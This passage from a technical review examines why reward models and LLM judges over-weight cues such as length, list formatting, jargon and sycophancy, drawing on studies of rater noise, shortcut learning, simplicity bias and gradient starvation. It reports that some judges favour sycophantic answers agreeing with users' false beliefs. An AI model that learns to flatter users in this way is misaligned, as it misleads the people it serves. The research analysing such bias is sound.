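Error rates of that size are plausible. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses the rule from measurement theory that no predictor's correlation with a noisy measurement can exceed the square root of the measurement's reliability. In the preference dataset MultiPref, agreement between raters was 0.268, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Treating this as the reliability of one vote gives a ceiling of 0.52, about what flipping 24% of the labels would produce. In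 HelpSteer2, another such dataset, agreement was 0.389, which gives a ceiling of 0.62.

But annotators can disagree without either being wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined disputed pairs by hand and concluded that more than 75% of the disagreements involved individual taste or an ambiguous prompt. Preferences about the amount of detail played a part in 38% of disputed pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. If half of all users want a short answer, a 50–50 vote correctly reflects their preferences and needs no adjustment.

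Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) add a third source of variation in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. A rater who finds both options reasonable must still choose one. The rater may choose based on something trivial, and a judge may choose based on something else. They recommend letting raters mark every option they consider reasonable. In their test with ratings of toxic comments, the judge that looked best by the usual agreement measures performed 34% worse than the one their method selected.

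Random rating errors cannot reverse the sign of a correlation, as long as raters are right more often than not. If people slightly dislike a cue, removing those errors would show a stronger dislike. So random error cannot explain the length result in the five-cue study, where the correlation was slightly negative for people and strongly positive for the reward model.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers systematic errors that push many raters in the same direction because the raters work under similar conditions. These errors can reverse a sign, and a reward model that fits the votes will learn them as if they were preferences.

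A researcher who knows the raters' error rates can correct for them. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a method that uses how often raters accept a correct answer and how often they accept an incorrect one. It works if the two rates differ. (With random flips, the difference is again 1 − 2e.) The method also assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent of the raters' mistakes once the true answer is known. If length misleads both the judge and the raters, this assumption fails and the judge looks better than it is.

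### Isolating a cue can remove the reason for using it

In the invented set of 1,000 pairs from the first section, the labellers care only about correct facts, but the longer answer wins 700 times because it usually has more of them. Suppose the two answers differ in facts in 800 pairs, and a judge can detect the difference in only a random half of those. It detects no difference in the other 600 pairs, and the longer answer wins 400 of them. A perfect learner with this limitation gives the longer answer a 0.67 probability of winning whenever it detects no difference in facts.

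Now a researcher pads an answer without adding facts. The labellers are indifferent, but the judge again detects no difference except length and assigns the longer answer a probability of 0.67. It gives length more weight than the labellers do, but it does not rely on length too much by the definition used here, because no judge with the same information could have predicted the original labels better. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) makes the general point that a judge calibrated on one distribution of pairs may not be calibrated on another.

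Unlike random error, this kind of confounding can reverse the sign of a cue's apparent effect. Jargon is a likely example. Answers with more jargon had a slight advantage in the Skywork training sample, perhaps because people who know a subject use its vocabulary, but people mostly rejected such answers when GPT-4o had added the jargon. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) similarly describes reward models trained on the Skywork data as exploiting surface cues that do predict the preferred response in that data.

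People may also judge a cue differently when it is the only difference between two responses. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters notice the cue more in that case, which could explain why their preference for structure was stronger, and for jargon weaker, than in the training labels. A perfect learner could not anticipate that change.

Length is harder to explain through confounding, because longer answers had hardly any advantage in the Skywork sample to begin with.

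Confounding in the test data causes a separate error, which the double rewrites described earlier are meant to remove. Reber and colleagues checked this with a classifier that predicts whether a film review is positive, a task for which length should matter little. They selected reviews so that the positive ones were increasingly long. A plain comparison then showed a growing effect of length, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero. Double rewriting isolates the judge's response to length, but it can't show whether the training data justified learning that response.

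### Does the bias come from the raters or the reward model?

Shapira and colleagues argue that the raters are responsible for sycophancy. When a prompt states a user's false belief, some possible answers agree with it and others correct it. The raters' bias, B_BT, is the average log-odds that people prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, taken over all such pairs and weighted by how likely a model is to write each answer. Δ is the average score of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting ones.

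Theorem 4 says that Δ is positive exactly when B_BT is positive, and the proof shows that the two are equal:

Δ = B_BT

The proof assumes a learner that has unlimited data and can assign any score to any answer. For a single pair, the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of people who prefer the first answer. The theorem also assumes that people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, so one set of scores can minimize the loss for every pair at once. Each difference in scores then equals the log-odds of people's choices, and the average difference equals the average log-odds. If people prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time in every pair, the reward gap is 0.20.

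The theorem applies to average log-odds, not win rates, and when answers vary, a win rate above 50% can coincide with negative average log-odds. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. People then prefer the agreeing answer 54% of the time overall. But the few very bad answers lower the average log-odds to −0.09, so the perfect learner scores corrections higher on average.

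Real choices may not fit a Bradley–Terry model at all. People might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, for example, and no set of scores can reproduce that. Theorem 5 covers such cases. Let ε be the average difference between people's true probabilities and the fitted ones, and suppose all these probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then

Δ ≥ B_BT − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

This guarantee is weak for small biases. If the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, an average error of two percentage points could remove 0.22, more than the whole bias of 0.20 in the example above. Shapira and colleagues also construct a set of four answers for which the raters' bias is +0.32 and the best-fitting reward gap is −0.07. The learner has unlimited data, so the change of sign comes entirely from the form of the model.

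They conclude that sycophancy is a property of people's preferences, not a failure of reward modelling. This conclusion depends mostly on the theorem's assumptions. In their experiments, language models wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. Public reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. They did not ask people to choose between the same answers, so the experiments measure Δ but not B_BT, and cannot show whether the reward models reproduced, exaggerated or reduced the raters' bias.

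Bharadwaj and colleagues, by contrast, write that the model develops an "exaggerated reliance" on cues. The two papers disagree largely because their assumptions differ. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited data, unrestricted scores and the same raters whose choices trained the model. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested finite networks trained on 80,000 pairs. They isolated the cues, used different raters and counted winners instead of using probabilities. Any of these differences could produce a gap, but the training process would be responsible only if the gap came from the limits on data or on the network.

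Their results on sycophancy itself are compatible. The reward models in the five-cue study chose the sycophantic answer no more often than people did. The LLM judges chose it much more often, but the theorem does not apply to them, because they are not Bradley–Terry models fitted to those raters' choices.

Leino and colleagues simulated data with equally common classes, for which the optimal classifier shows no bias. Ordinary training on few examples gave weak features too much weight, and the excess shrank as the amount of data grew.

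### Which findings survive

The preference for padding is the bias least explained by what a perfect learner would do. People chose the longer version in 33.7% of the pairs with a clear majority, which is what a majority of three would produce if each rater chose it about 39% of the time. If the pairs were all alike, a perfect learner forced to pick one version would never choose the longer one. The reward models chose it 60.1% of the time, so forced choice makes the gap harder to explain.

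There is one way around this. People could be almost evenly split on 60% of the pairs, leaning very slightly towards the longer answer, and strongly against it on the rest. A perfect learner would then match the reward models' rate. But the three raters would have been unanimous on about 32 of the 89 pairs, and they were unanimous on only 14. ("Tie" votes may have lowered that number, though probably not by enough.)

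Vagueness shows a similar reversal, and the training labels don't seem to have favoured vague answers either. That result is less certain because some of the vague answers were also formatted as lists. For jargon, confounding could explain much of the gap.

It is also uncertain how much of the LLM judges' preference for sycophantic answers a perfect learner would share. Raters agreed with one another on those pairs about as often as they would by chance. When people are that close to indifferent, even a slight preference for the sycophantic answer could lead a perfect learner to choose it nearly every time.

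Two other results do not depend on comparing a judge's picks with people's votes. First, Singhal and colleagues halved the correlation between length and score on WebGPT without losing accuracy. Second, the MultiPref reward model trained on every vote was almost as confident about pairs that divided raters as about pairs they agreed on. It gave its favoured answer an average probability of 0.663 when raters were divided and 0.669 when they agreed. A perfect learner should be less confident about divided pairs, as far as it can recognise them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues identified these pairs better with a model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, so the text contains some of the information that the standard model missed.

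A direct test of excess reliance would measure both sides of Shapira and colleagues' equation on the same pairs. Researchers would collect individual votes from the people who labelled the training data, or others like them, and fit

P(a person chooses the version with more of the cue) = σ(a × Δr + b)

where Δr is the judge's score for that version minus its score for the other. The factor a corrects for general over- or underconfidence. For a perfect learner tested on the kind of pairs it learned from, b is zero. A negative b means that the judge gives the cue more credit than people do. With three votes on each of 100 pairs, the standard error of b would be at least 0.12, too large to detect a bias of 0.20 reliably, while 1,000 votes could bring it down to about 0.06.

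Running the test on both ordinary and counterfactual pairs would help identify the cause. If b is negative only on the counterfactual pairs, the likely cause is confounding or a change in people's standards. If b is negative on ordinary pairs too, the judge is overweighting the cue even on the kind of data it learned from. LLM judges are harder to test this way because they give no scores. Researchers can use the probabilities of the possible verdicts instead, but *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that the spread of those probabilities was at best weakly correlated with how much people disagreed.

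## Why does a network prefer a cue that is easy to extract?

Training strengthens a cue faster when the cue stands out in the input, so a network can depend on it before a cue that is more reliable but harder to extract has had much effect. Experiments with synthetic data and images show this clearly, and experiments with pretrained language models show something similar for grammar. The same probably happens in reward models. But ease of extraction alone can't explain their preference for padding, because in the theory an easy cue gains weight only if it predicts the labels at least a little.

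### Simple features can displace better ones

Researchers call such a cue a shortcut, a term that Hermann and colleagues take from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2020 paper by Robert Geirhos and colleagues. A shortcut works on the training data and on test data of the same kind, but fails on other data. For example, image classifiers often identify objects by texture, while people use shape. Such a classifier might recognise most cats but mistake a hairless one for an elephant because of its wrinkled skin.

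A common explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training methods to find simple functions. This often helps, because simple functions tend to work on new data too. But Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that it can also make a network less accurate. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if all the positive examples are on one side and all the negative ones are on the other, and six if the two classes alternate in seven bands.

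In their most striking test, Shah and colleagues gave each example 50 features. One was simple but noisy, and matched the label 95% of the time. The other 49 were of the seven-band kind, and each matched the label perfectly. Small networks trained on this data reached about 95% accuracy. Shuffling the simple feature cut their accuracy to 50%, while shuffling all the others made no difference. The networks could learn the banded features, since they reached 100% accuracy when trained without the simple one. Tuning the learning rate and other training settings did not help. The best possible predictor would ignore the simple feature, so any weight the networks gave it was too much.

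The same happened with images that had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or a truck. The digit and the vehicle both indicated the label, but four standard image networks used only the digit. One of these networks reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to use the photographs alone.

### Setting predictivity and availability separately

These experiments compare features of very different kinds, so it is hard to say how much more available one is than another. Hermann and colleagues built a dataset in which they could set predictivity and availability independently. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature. Each number follows a normal distribution with mean yμ and standard deviation 1, and within each class the two have a correlation of 0.6. The sign of z is the best guess at the label from that feature alone,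 and it is right with probability

ρ = Φ(μ)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. They fixed the core feature's predictivity at 0.9, which makes μ_c 1.28, and kept the shortcut's at or below that.

The network doesn't see the two numbers directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

where w_s and w_c are random directions and the α's set how strongly each feature shows up in the input. The ratio α_s/α_c is the shortcut's advantage in availability, and it went as high as 64. Amplifying a feature adds no information, because a learner can simply divide by the same factor. A statistically optimal classifier therefore gives the same verdicts whatever the ratio.

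With these settings, a classifier's best weights on the shortcut z_s and the core feature z_c are proportional to μ_s − 0.6μ_c and μ_c − 0.6μ_s. If both features are right 90% of the time, they should get equal weight. If the core feature stays at 90% but the shortcut is right only 85% of the time, the shortcut should get 0.4 times the core feature's weight. At 78%, it should get none. The shortcut still predicts the label fairly well alone, but it has no conditional predictivity because its link with the label is no stronger than its correlation with the core feature already implies.

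Hermann and colleagues trained networks on 3,200 examples and tested each on a grid of 900 combinations of values for the shortcut (z_s) and the core feature (z_c). They scored reliance from −1, when a network's verdicts followed only the core feature, to +1, when they followed only the shortcut. They then subtracted the optimal classifier's score to get the bias. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied on it more than on the core feature even though it was less predictive. In one case shown in the paper, the bias was 0.53.

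Amplification was not the only way to produce the bias. It also appeared when both features had the same strength but the core feature first passed through extra random nonlinear layers, which made it harder to recover. Networks with linear units showed little bias, while those with either of two standard nonlinear units showed much more. (Deeper networks were also more biased.)

Such a bias would barely show up in accuracy here either. When the shortcut is right 85% of the time, the optimal classifier is right 90.7% of the time. A classifier that weighted the two features equally would give the shortcut far too much weight but still be right 90.2% of the time.

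### From synthetic numbers to photographs

Hermann and colleagues explored availability in images by drawing a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. A standard image network, ResNet-18, relied too much on the circle when the circle was larger. When the circle was four times as available as the square, the network favoured it even if its colour was the less reliable cue. Size may therefore help explain why classifiers often rely on the background, which usually fills more of a picture than the object does.

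They then used Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes land birds and water birds onto photographs of land or water. The type of bird matched the label 99% of the time, and they varied how often the background matched it. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on test images where bird and background agreed and fell on images where they conflicted. Both changes were much larger than they would be for an optimal classifier. They found the same pattern in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task was to predict whether people had labelled a face "attractive" and the shortcut was whether the person was smiling.

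Hermann and colleagues infer from this excess sensitivity that the background is more available than the bird. Taken alone, that explanation would be circular, because the only evidence of high availability would be the reliance it is supposed to explain. A network trained on about 1,200 images may also recognise birds poorly, which would partly justify using the background. The optimal classifier presumably doesn't have that limitation.

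Their further experiments are more convincing because they changed the background's availability directly. They enlarged the bird, cut out parts of the background, removed the background's colour or fine detail, or covered the background with noise. Networks then relied more on the bird, even when the background was just as predictive. The effect also appeared in a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, although pretraining somewhat reduced the network's reliance on the background.

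### Why nonlinear networks should show the bias

The mathematical argument uses the neural tangent kernel, a function that describes how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. In a very wide network the kernel hardly changes during training, which makes learning much easier to analyse. The kernel has a set of eigenfunctions, which are patterns of output that training adjusts independently of one another. Each has an eigenvalue λ that sets how fast the network learns it. With squared-error loss and learning rate η, the error left in a pattern after time t is

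error(t) = e^(−ηλt) × error(0)

If one pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of another, the network learns it faster. Training that stops after removing 99% of the error in the first pattern will have removed only 37% of the error in the second.

Hermann and colleagues use the kernel to ask how the learned function changes when one feature becomes slightly more available. In a linear network there is only one pattern to learn, so amplifying a feature rescales the output without changing its shape, and neither feature has an advantage. A network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, has two patterns in their approximation, and their balance can shift. Let a be a feature's availability. The direction of the bias is then the sign of

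(a_s²μ_s² − a_c²μ_c²)(a_s − a_c)

A positive sign means the network is more sensitive to the more available feature. When the shortcut is more available, the second factor is positive, so the sign is positive if a_sμ_s > a_cμ_c. Higher availability can make up for lower predictivity because only their product matters.

Suppose a core feature is right 90% of the time and a shortcut is right 75% of the time, so μ_c is 1.28 and μ_s is 0.67. If the shortcut is twice as available as the core feature, the expression is (4 × 0.455 − 1.642) × 1 = 0.18, and the network is more sensitive to the shortcut. If the shortcut is only 1.5 times as available, the expression is −0.31, and the network is more sensitive to the core feature. The table gives the break-even point for other shortcuts.

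| Shortcut matches the label | μ_s | Availability needed, relative to the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.28 | more than 1 |
| 85% | 1.04 | more than 1.24 |
| 75% | 0.67 | more than 1.90 |
| 60% | 0.25 | more than 5.06 |
| 50% | 0 | no amount is enough |

These thresholds indicate the direction of the bias, but they are not predictions for real networks. The derivation assumes a very wide network with a single hidden layer, approximates the kernel with a quadratic, and treats the spread of the data around each class mean as small. The two sensitivities are identical up to the eighth derivative and differ only at the ninth, so the theorem gives the sign of the bias but little information about its size. The theorem also compares the two features with each other, whereas excess reliance is measured against the best predictor.

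Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, object to the assumption of small spread because it doesn't hold for real images. They study linear networks on clustered data, in which most examples belong to clusters that fit the shortcut and a few to clusters that contradict it. The bigger clusters produce patterns with larger eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut first. This supports the idea that a network learns an available feature sooner, but it shows that availability also depends on how many training examples share the feature.

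The speed of learning can't explain a bias that remains once training is complete. Lim and colleagues therefore also work out the weights a linear network ends up with. If the clusters lie in perpendicular directions, the weight on cluster k has size

w_k = π_k m_k / (V + π_k m_k²)

where π_k is its share of the data, m_k is the distance of its centre from zero, and V is the average variance within clusters. Suppose two large clusters each hold 45% of the examples and two small ones each hold 5%, with every centre at distance 1. When V is 1, a large cluster has a weight of 0.31 and a small one has 0.05, more than six times less. When V is 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. The imbalance thus comes from the scatter that the earlier analysis left out.

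The formula gives the weights that minimise squared error, so a linear network that matches it is the best linear predictor of the labels. Such a network has not overweighted any cue by the standard of other linear predictors, though it may still do badly on data where the shortcut fails. The result does show that a linear network can depend heavily on a shortcut, even if amplification does not particularly favour the shortcut.

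Lim and colleagues also tested ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA. They measured availability as the match between a set of labels and the kernel's leading patterns, and the shortcut labels scored higher than the true ones. But they chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so some match with the network's preferences is unsurprising. A cleaner result comes from handwritten digits with a small patch in the corner that usually indicated the label. The patch's measured availability rose when it grew from one pixel to 7 × 7.

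### Do transformers behave this way?

Most learned judges are transformers, unlike most of the networks described so far. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compared small transformers with simple fully connected networks on parity features. A parity feature is a string of bits whose answer is 1 if a hidden half of the positions contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Longer strings make the feature less available, and flipping some of the answers makes it less predictive.

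The transformers coped better with unreliable features than the simple networks did, but worse with long ones. Both often benefited from their bias towards structure. With a reliable 16-bit feature, 8,000 training examples were enough to learn the exact rule, although they covered only about an eighth of the possible strings. (The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings, so the comparison isn't only about architecture.)

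One of Paren's tests resembles the position of a judge with many weak cues. Each example contained five short features that each matched the label 60% of the time and one longer feature that always matched it. If the five err independently, their majority would be right 68% of the time, so a network that relied on them instead of the perfect feature would lose about 32 percentage points of accuracy. Simple networks and transformers trained on 8,000 examples both fitted about 99.9% of the training labels, but they failed to use the perfect feature once it reached 10 bits, or 14 bits if the weak features were only two bits long. Using fresh examples at every step improved the simple networks, but the transformers often did worse, apparently because the varied data slowed their training.

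A preference for the more available feature can disappear with enough data and training, at least when there are only two features and neither is extremely hard. In another of the tests, Paren paired an 8-bit feature that was right 85% of the time with a feature of 6 to 12 bits whose reliability varied. With at least 80,000 examples, both kinds of network used the more reliable feature in every case, even when it was longer. The transformers also got more training steps as the dataset grew.

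In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) randomly flipped bits in the training inputs and tested whether transformers could still recover the original function. They measured a function's complexity by its sensitivity, which is the sum, over all input bits, of the probability that flipping that bit changes the answer. A function that copies one bit has a sensitivity of 1, and the parity of ten bits has a sensitivity of 10.

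Networks learn simpler functions partly because noise makes a simpler function the better predictor. If noise flips each bit with probability 0.2, the best predictor for a random function of n bits has an average sensitivity (the average number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone) of about 0.34n, compared with 0.5n for the function itself. A perfect learner would also choose the simpler function, so this part of the simplicity is not a bias.

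Peters and colleagues then built a case in which a simple function and the true one were almost equally accurate on the noisy data. The transformers learned the simple one. When the researchers added a penalty for simple solutions to the loss, some transformers learned the true function, though only for a narrow range of penalties. Because the two functions were almost equally accurate, this is good evidence that a preference for simplicity was responsible. But the inputs were random bits, and the data may have been noisier than many real datasets.

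### How far this applies to judges

Length and list markup are probably easier for a reward model to extract than correctness. A list leaves markers throughout a response, much as a background fills a photograph, whereas a single digit can make an answer wrong. Changing that digit leaves the length the same, so correctness is the more sensitive function. Length is also measured the same way whether the topic is cooking or history, so a reward model can learn one rule about it from thousands of preference pairs, while judging correctness takes different knowledge for each topic. These are inferences from the experiments on bits and images, and the reward model's pretraining could change which cues are easier to extract.

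In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) measured how easily features can be extracted from pretrained language models. They used probing, which means training a classifier to recover a feature from a model's internal state, in this case its representation of a sentence. They then calculated how many bits it would take to transmit the correct answers with the classifier's help. An easily extracted feature takes few bits because the classifier soon predicts it well.

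Next, they trained several language models to recognise grammatical sentences, using 20 datasets. In each dataset, a surface cue such as length or a certain word tended to accompany good grammar. They added ungrammatical sentences that had the cue and counted how many of these counterexamples each model needed to classify almost perfectly. The easier grammar was to extract relative to the cue, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When grammar was easier to extract than the cue, the models learned the right rule without any counterexamples.

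In all four datasets that used length as a cue, BERT and GPT-2 extracted length more easily than grammaticality. In one of them, BERT's figures were 28 bits for length and 443 for grammaticality. But another surface cue, whether the nouns were singular or plural, was sometimes much harder to extract than grammaticality, so the availability of a cue has to be measured rather than assumed from how superficial it looks to people.

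Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown the relationship to be causal, because they compared features without changing how extractable any one of them was. Grammar is also a much narrower target than the quality of an answer. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern when they trained GPT-2 with a learned reward. The model needed counterexamples in 1%, 5% or 50% of the training data to stop following the wrong feature, depending on how hard the right one was to extract. However, their experiment tested the policy, not the judge that supplied the reward.

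Pretraining may also make the better feature easier to use. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa on sentences that fitted a grammatical rule and a surface rule equally well. They concluded that pretraining can teach a model to prefer the grammatical rule, but only with a great deal of data. Better pretraining may also explain why the newer reward models in *One Bias After Another* could tell right maths answers from wrong ones when the old DeBERTa model could not, though their training data had also changed.

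Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that networks suppress features they don't use for classification, but that a classifier can often still partly recover them. A reward model might therefore contain usable information about whether an answer is right, even if that information barely affects its score. Probing a judge for correctness would not settle whether its scores depend on correctness.

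Reward models can learn formatting preferences quickly, which fits this account. Zhang and colleagues created a clear preference for lists with about 100 added pairs. But we can't say that reward models learn to prefer lists unusually fast without a similar test of how many pairs it takes to teach a preference for correct answers.

Length is harder to fit. In the WebGPT comparisons, the longer answer won 55.7% of the time, which corresponds to a μ of 0.14. Singhal and colleagues' less length-dependent reward model matched 62.5% of the labels, or a μ of 0.32. If that model's accuracy is a rough measure of how well a judge can detect quality, then under the sign condition length would dominate if it were more than 2.2 times as available as quality. That seems possible, but the exact figure isn't reliable because real answers don't follow the assumptions behind it.

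In the Skywork data, by contrast, longer answers had hardly any advantage, yet reward models trained on it chose padded answers far more often than people did. Under the sign condition, a cue that doesn't predict the labels can't dominate, however available it is. The initial preference for length would have to come from somewhere else, and availability could then help it grow. Availability also doesn't favour long answers over short ones, so the newer reward models that penalise wordy correct answers may be following the same easily extracted cue in the opposite direction.

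An experiment could test whether a cue's availability causes reward models to rely on it by changing how easy the cue is to extract while keeping the labels fixed. Researchers could train one reward model on ordinary responses and another on the same responses with each list marker replaced by an inconspicuous symbol, which would make lists harder to detect but not impossible. They would then test each model on counterfactual pairs in its own training format. If the second model relied less on lists while predicting the preference labels equally well, availability would be the likely cause. If it relied on lists just as much, something else would have to explain the reliance, perhaps the labels or what the language model had learned about lists before preference training.

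## Why does fitting the training labels not remove the excess weight?

A reward model can fit the training labels without giving each cue the right weight. The loss measures only how well the scores match the labels, so it falls just as far if the model uses an easy cue for the pairs that follow it and memorises the rest. Once every pair fits, there is almost no error left to correct. Experiments with synthetic data and images show this clearly. In the one direct test on reward models, the models memorised pairs in which the shorter answer had won, yet still favoured longer answers in pairs they had not seen. This matches only part of the pattern, because the test doesn't show that they favoured length more than a perfect learner would.

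### Pairs that already fit teach very little

Training on a preference pair widens the gap d, which is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The slope of the Bradley–Terry loss sets how strongly each pair pulls:

pull = 1 − σ(d)

The pull falls from 0.5 at a gap of 0 to 0.018 at a gap of 4, which is about 28 times weaker. If one easy cue brings most pairs to a gap of 4, those pairs then contribute almost nothing to training, even if they also contain evidence about correctness. The network has to learn about correctness from the few pairs that the cue gets wrong.

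*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) argues that this is a leading reason why networks learn some useful features and neglect others. (The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which showed that common features slow the learning of rarer ones.) In one of the 2020 paper's examples, a network learned to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both coordinates and drew a curved boundary. When the researchers moved the groups just far enough apart for a straight line to work, it came to rely on the horizontal coordinate alone. Neither longer training nor standard remedies such as weight decay, which penalises large weights, changed that.

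They also prove a version of this for very wide networks with two overlapping features. Let s₁ be the strength of the stronger feature and z₂ the trained network's response to the weaker one. Then

dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0

Strengthening the dominant feature therefore slows the network's learning of the other feature and also reduces how much the network uses it at the end of training. *Complexity Matters* (2024) similarly found in experiments that simpler or more predictive shortcuts slowed the learning of the better feature, and that networks kept the shortcut after they had fully learned the better feature.

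Length is probably too weak a cue to starve other features on its own. In the WebGPT comparisons, a calibrated judge that used only length would score the longer answer 0.23 higher, and the pairs it got right would still pull with a strength of 0.44. Starvation requires confident predictions, which could come from several cues together or from memorisation. Singhal and colleagues found that most pairs never reached a large gap, so they presumably kept pulling at close to full strength. Their pulls may have cancelled out because the labels conflicted or because the reward model couldn't detect what made one answer better.

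How much a pair teaches also depends on how different its two responses look inside the network. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, work this out for reward models. If h is the network's internal state at the end of a response, the update to the layer that produces the score has size

(1 − σ(d)) × ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖

If two programs differ by a single bug, the reward model's internal states for them might be a distance of 1 apart. If the model narrowly prefers the wrong program (d = −0.5), the update has size 0.62. For two very different answers whose internal states are a distance of 10 apart, the update has size 2.7 even if the model already ranks them correctly (d = 1).

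To even out the updates, Xie and colleagues gave less weight to pairs whose answers were far apart and more to pairs whose answers were close together. Accuracy on reasoning questions, where the two answers tend to be most alike, rose by 3 to 8 points in four combinations of base model and dataset. But on the hard setting of RM-Bench, where style and substance conflict, accuracy rose only from 29.5% to 32.5%, still well below the 50% expected from guessing. Weak updates from similar pairs may help explain why reward models miss subtle errors, but they don't seem to explain most of the reliance on style.

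### A perfect feature can lose to a shortcut

Starvation may do more than slow the learning of better features, so even long training may not fix the problem. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show this in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples, each with 300 numbers and a label of +1 or −1. One number always equalled the label. Another was ten times as large, and its sign matched the label 90% of the time. The other 298 were random noise. The loss was cross-entropy, of which the Bradley–Terry loss is a special case.

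The best predictor would use only the perfect feature. After 50,000 passes through the data, the model classified every training example correctly, and its loss was around a billionth. But on test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%.

Many sets of weights can fit the training labels perfectly, and the excess weight remains because of which set the training method finds. An example's margin is its label multiplied by the model's output, much like the gap d for a preference pair. When a linear model can classify every example correctly, gradient descent moves it towards the max-margin solution, which is the set of weights with the lowest sum of squares that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

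A made-up case with 1,000 noise features, in which only ten examples contradict the shortcut, shows why the shortcut can be cheaper:

- The perfect feature has values of +1 and −1, so using it alone takes a weight of 1 and costs 1.
- The shortcut has values of +10 and −10, so a weight of 0.1 is enough and costs 0.01. That gives the ten contradicting examples a margin of −1.
- Small weights spread over the noise features can raise those ten margins to 1, because each example has its own pattern of noise. This costs about 0.04.

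The shortcut and the noise together add up to about 0.05. The noise weights also shift the other examples' margins slightly, but the total stays far below 1 even after correcting for that.

Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature when fewer than a tenth of the examples contradict the shortcut, the shortcut is large enough, and there are enough noise features. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples.

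The paper then changed the loss so that it rises again once a margin passes a threshold. This favours equal margins, which only the perfect feature provides in the paper's example. With the new loss, the linear model now classified almost all the test data correctly. The change also helped with real text. In CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and mentions of demographic groups serve as a shortcut. Accuracy on the worst-affected group of comments was 60.1% with the ordinary loss and between 67.8% and 69.9% with four versions of the new one.

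One of those four was a penalty on large outputs, which Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed to prevent gradient starvation. Puli and colleagues show that their linear example violates an assumption of the starvation theory. The penalty works there too, so its success doesn't show which explanation is right.

Reward models differ from this example because people's preferences conflict, so no feature predicts the labels perfectly. The max-margin solution also describes the end of very long training, while a reward model may predict new pairs best after a single pass through the data. Still, the example shows that a low training loss is not evidence that a network has chosen the better feature.

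### Memorised exceptions

The noise features in Puli and colleagues' example let the model memorise individual examples. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) tested how much this memorisation matters by training a model on a similar task with and without noise features. The shortcut again matched the label 90% of the time.

Without noise features, the model learned the shortcut first and classified most examples correctly. The exceptions still had a high loss, which the model could reduce only by using the better feature. It gradually did so, and then classified new examples correctly whether or not they fitted the shortcut. With noise features, the model started the same way but then memorised the exceptions. Their loss fell to zero, so training no longer pushed the model to use the better feature, and it failed on new exceptions.

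Bayat and colleagues also looked for memorisation in Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. They estimated how much each training image affected the network's prediction for that same image. The effect was larger for birds on an unusual background, such as water birds on land, which suggests the network had memorised more of them.

Memorisation isn't always harmful. If a label is wrong, memorising it as an exception leaves the general rule intact. When the shorter answer wins a pair in preference data, the labeller may have made a mistake, or the shorter answer may have been better in a way the reward model hasn't learned to detect. Memorising the pair is the right response to a mistake but wastes the evidence in a correct label, and the loss is the same in both cases.

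These theories apply better to strong shortcuts than to weak ones. Puli and colleagues' proof covers only shortcuts that more than 90% of the training examples follow. Bayat and colleagues' theorem requires only slightly more than half, but it applies in the limit of infinite training data. In human preference data, the longer answer wins roughly 56% to 58% of the time, which would leave tens of thousands of exceptions in a set of 80,000 pairs.

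Memorisation does not explain all reliance on a cue either. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes how Moya and colleagues studied a method that trains the policy directly on preference pairs. They traced part of the reliance to the cue's average advantage in the data and its correlation with quality. Adding more pairs of the same kind removes neither. A perfect learner might also show some of that reliance.

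### What do reward models memorise?

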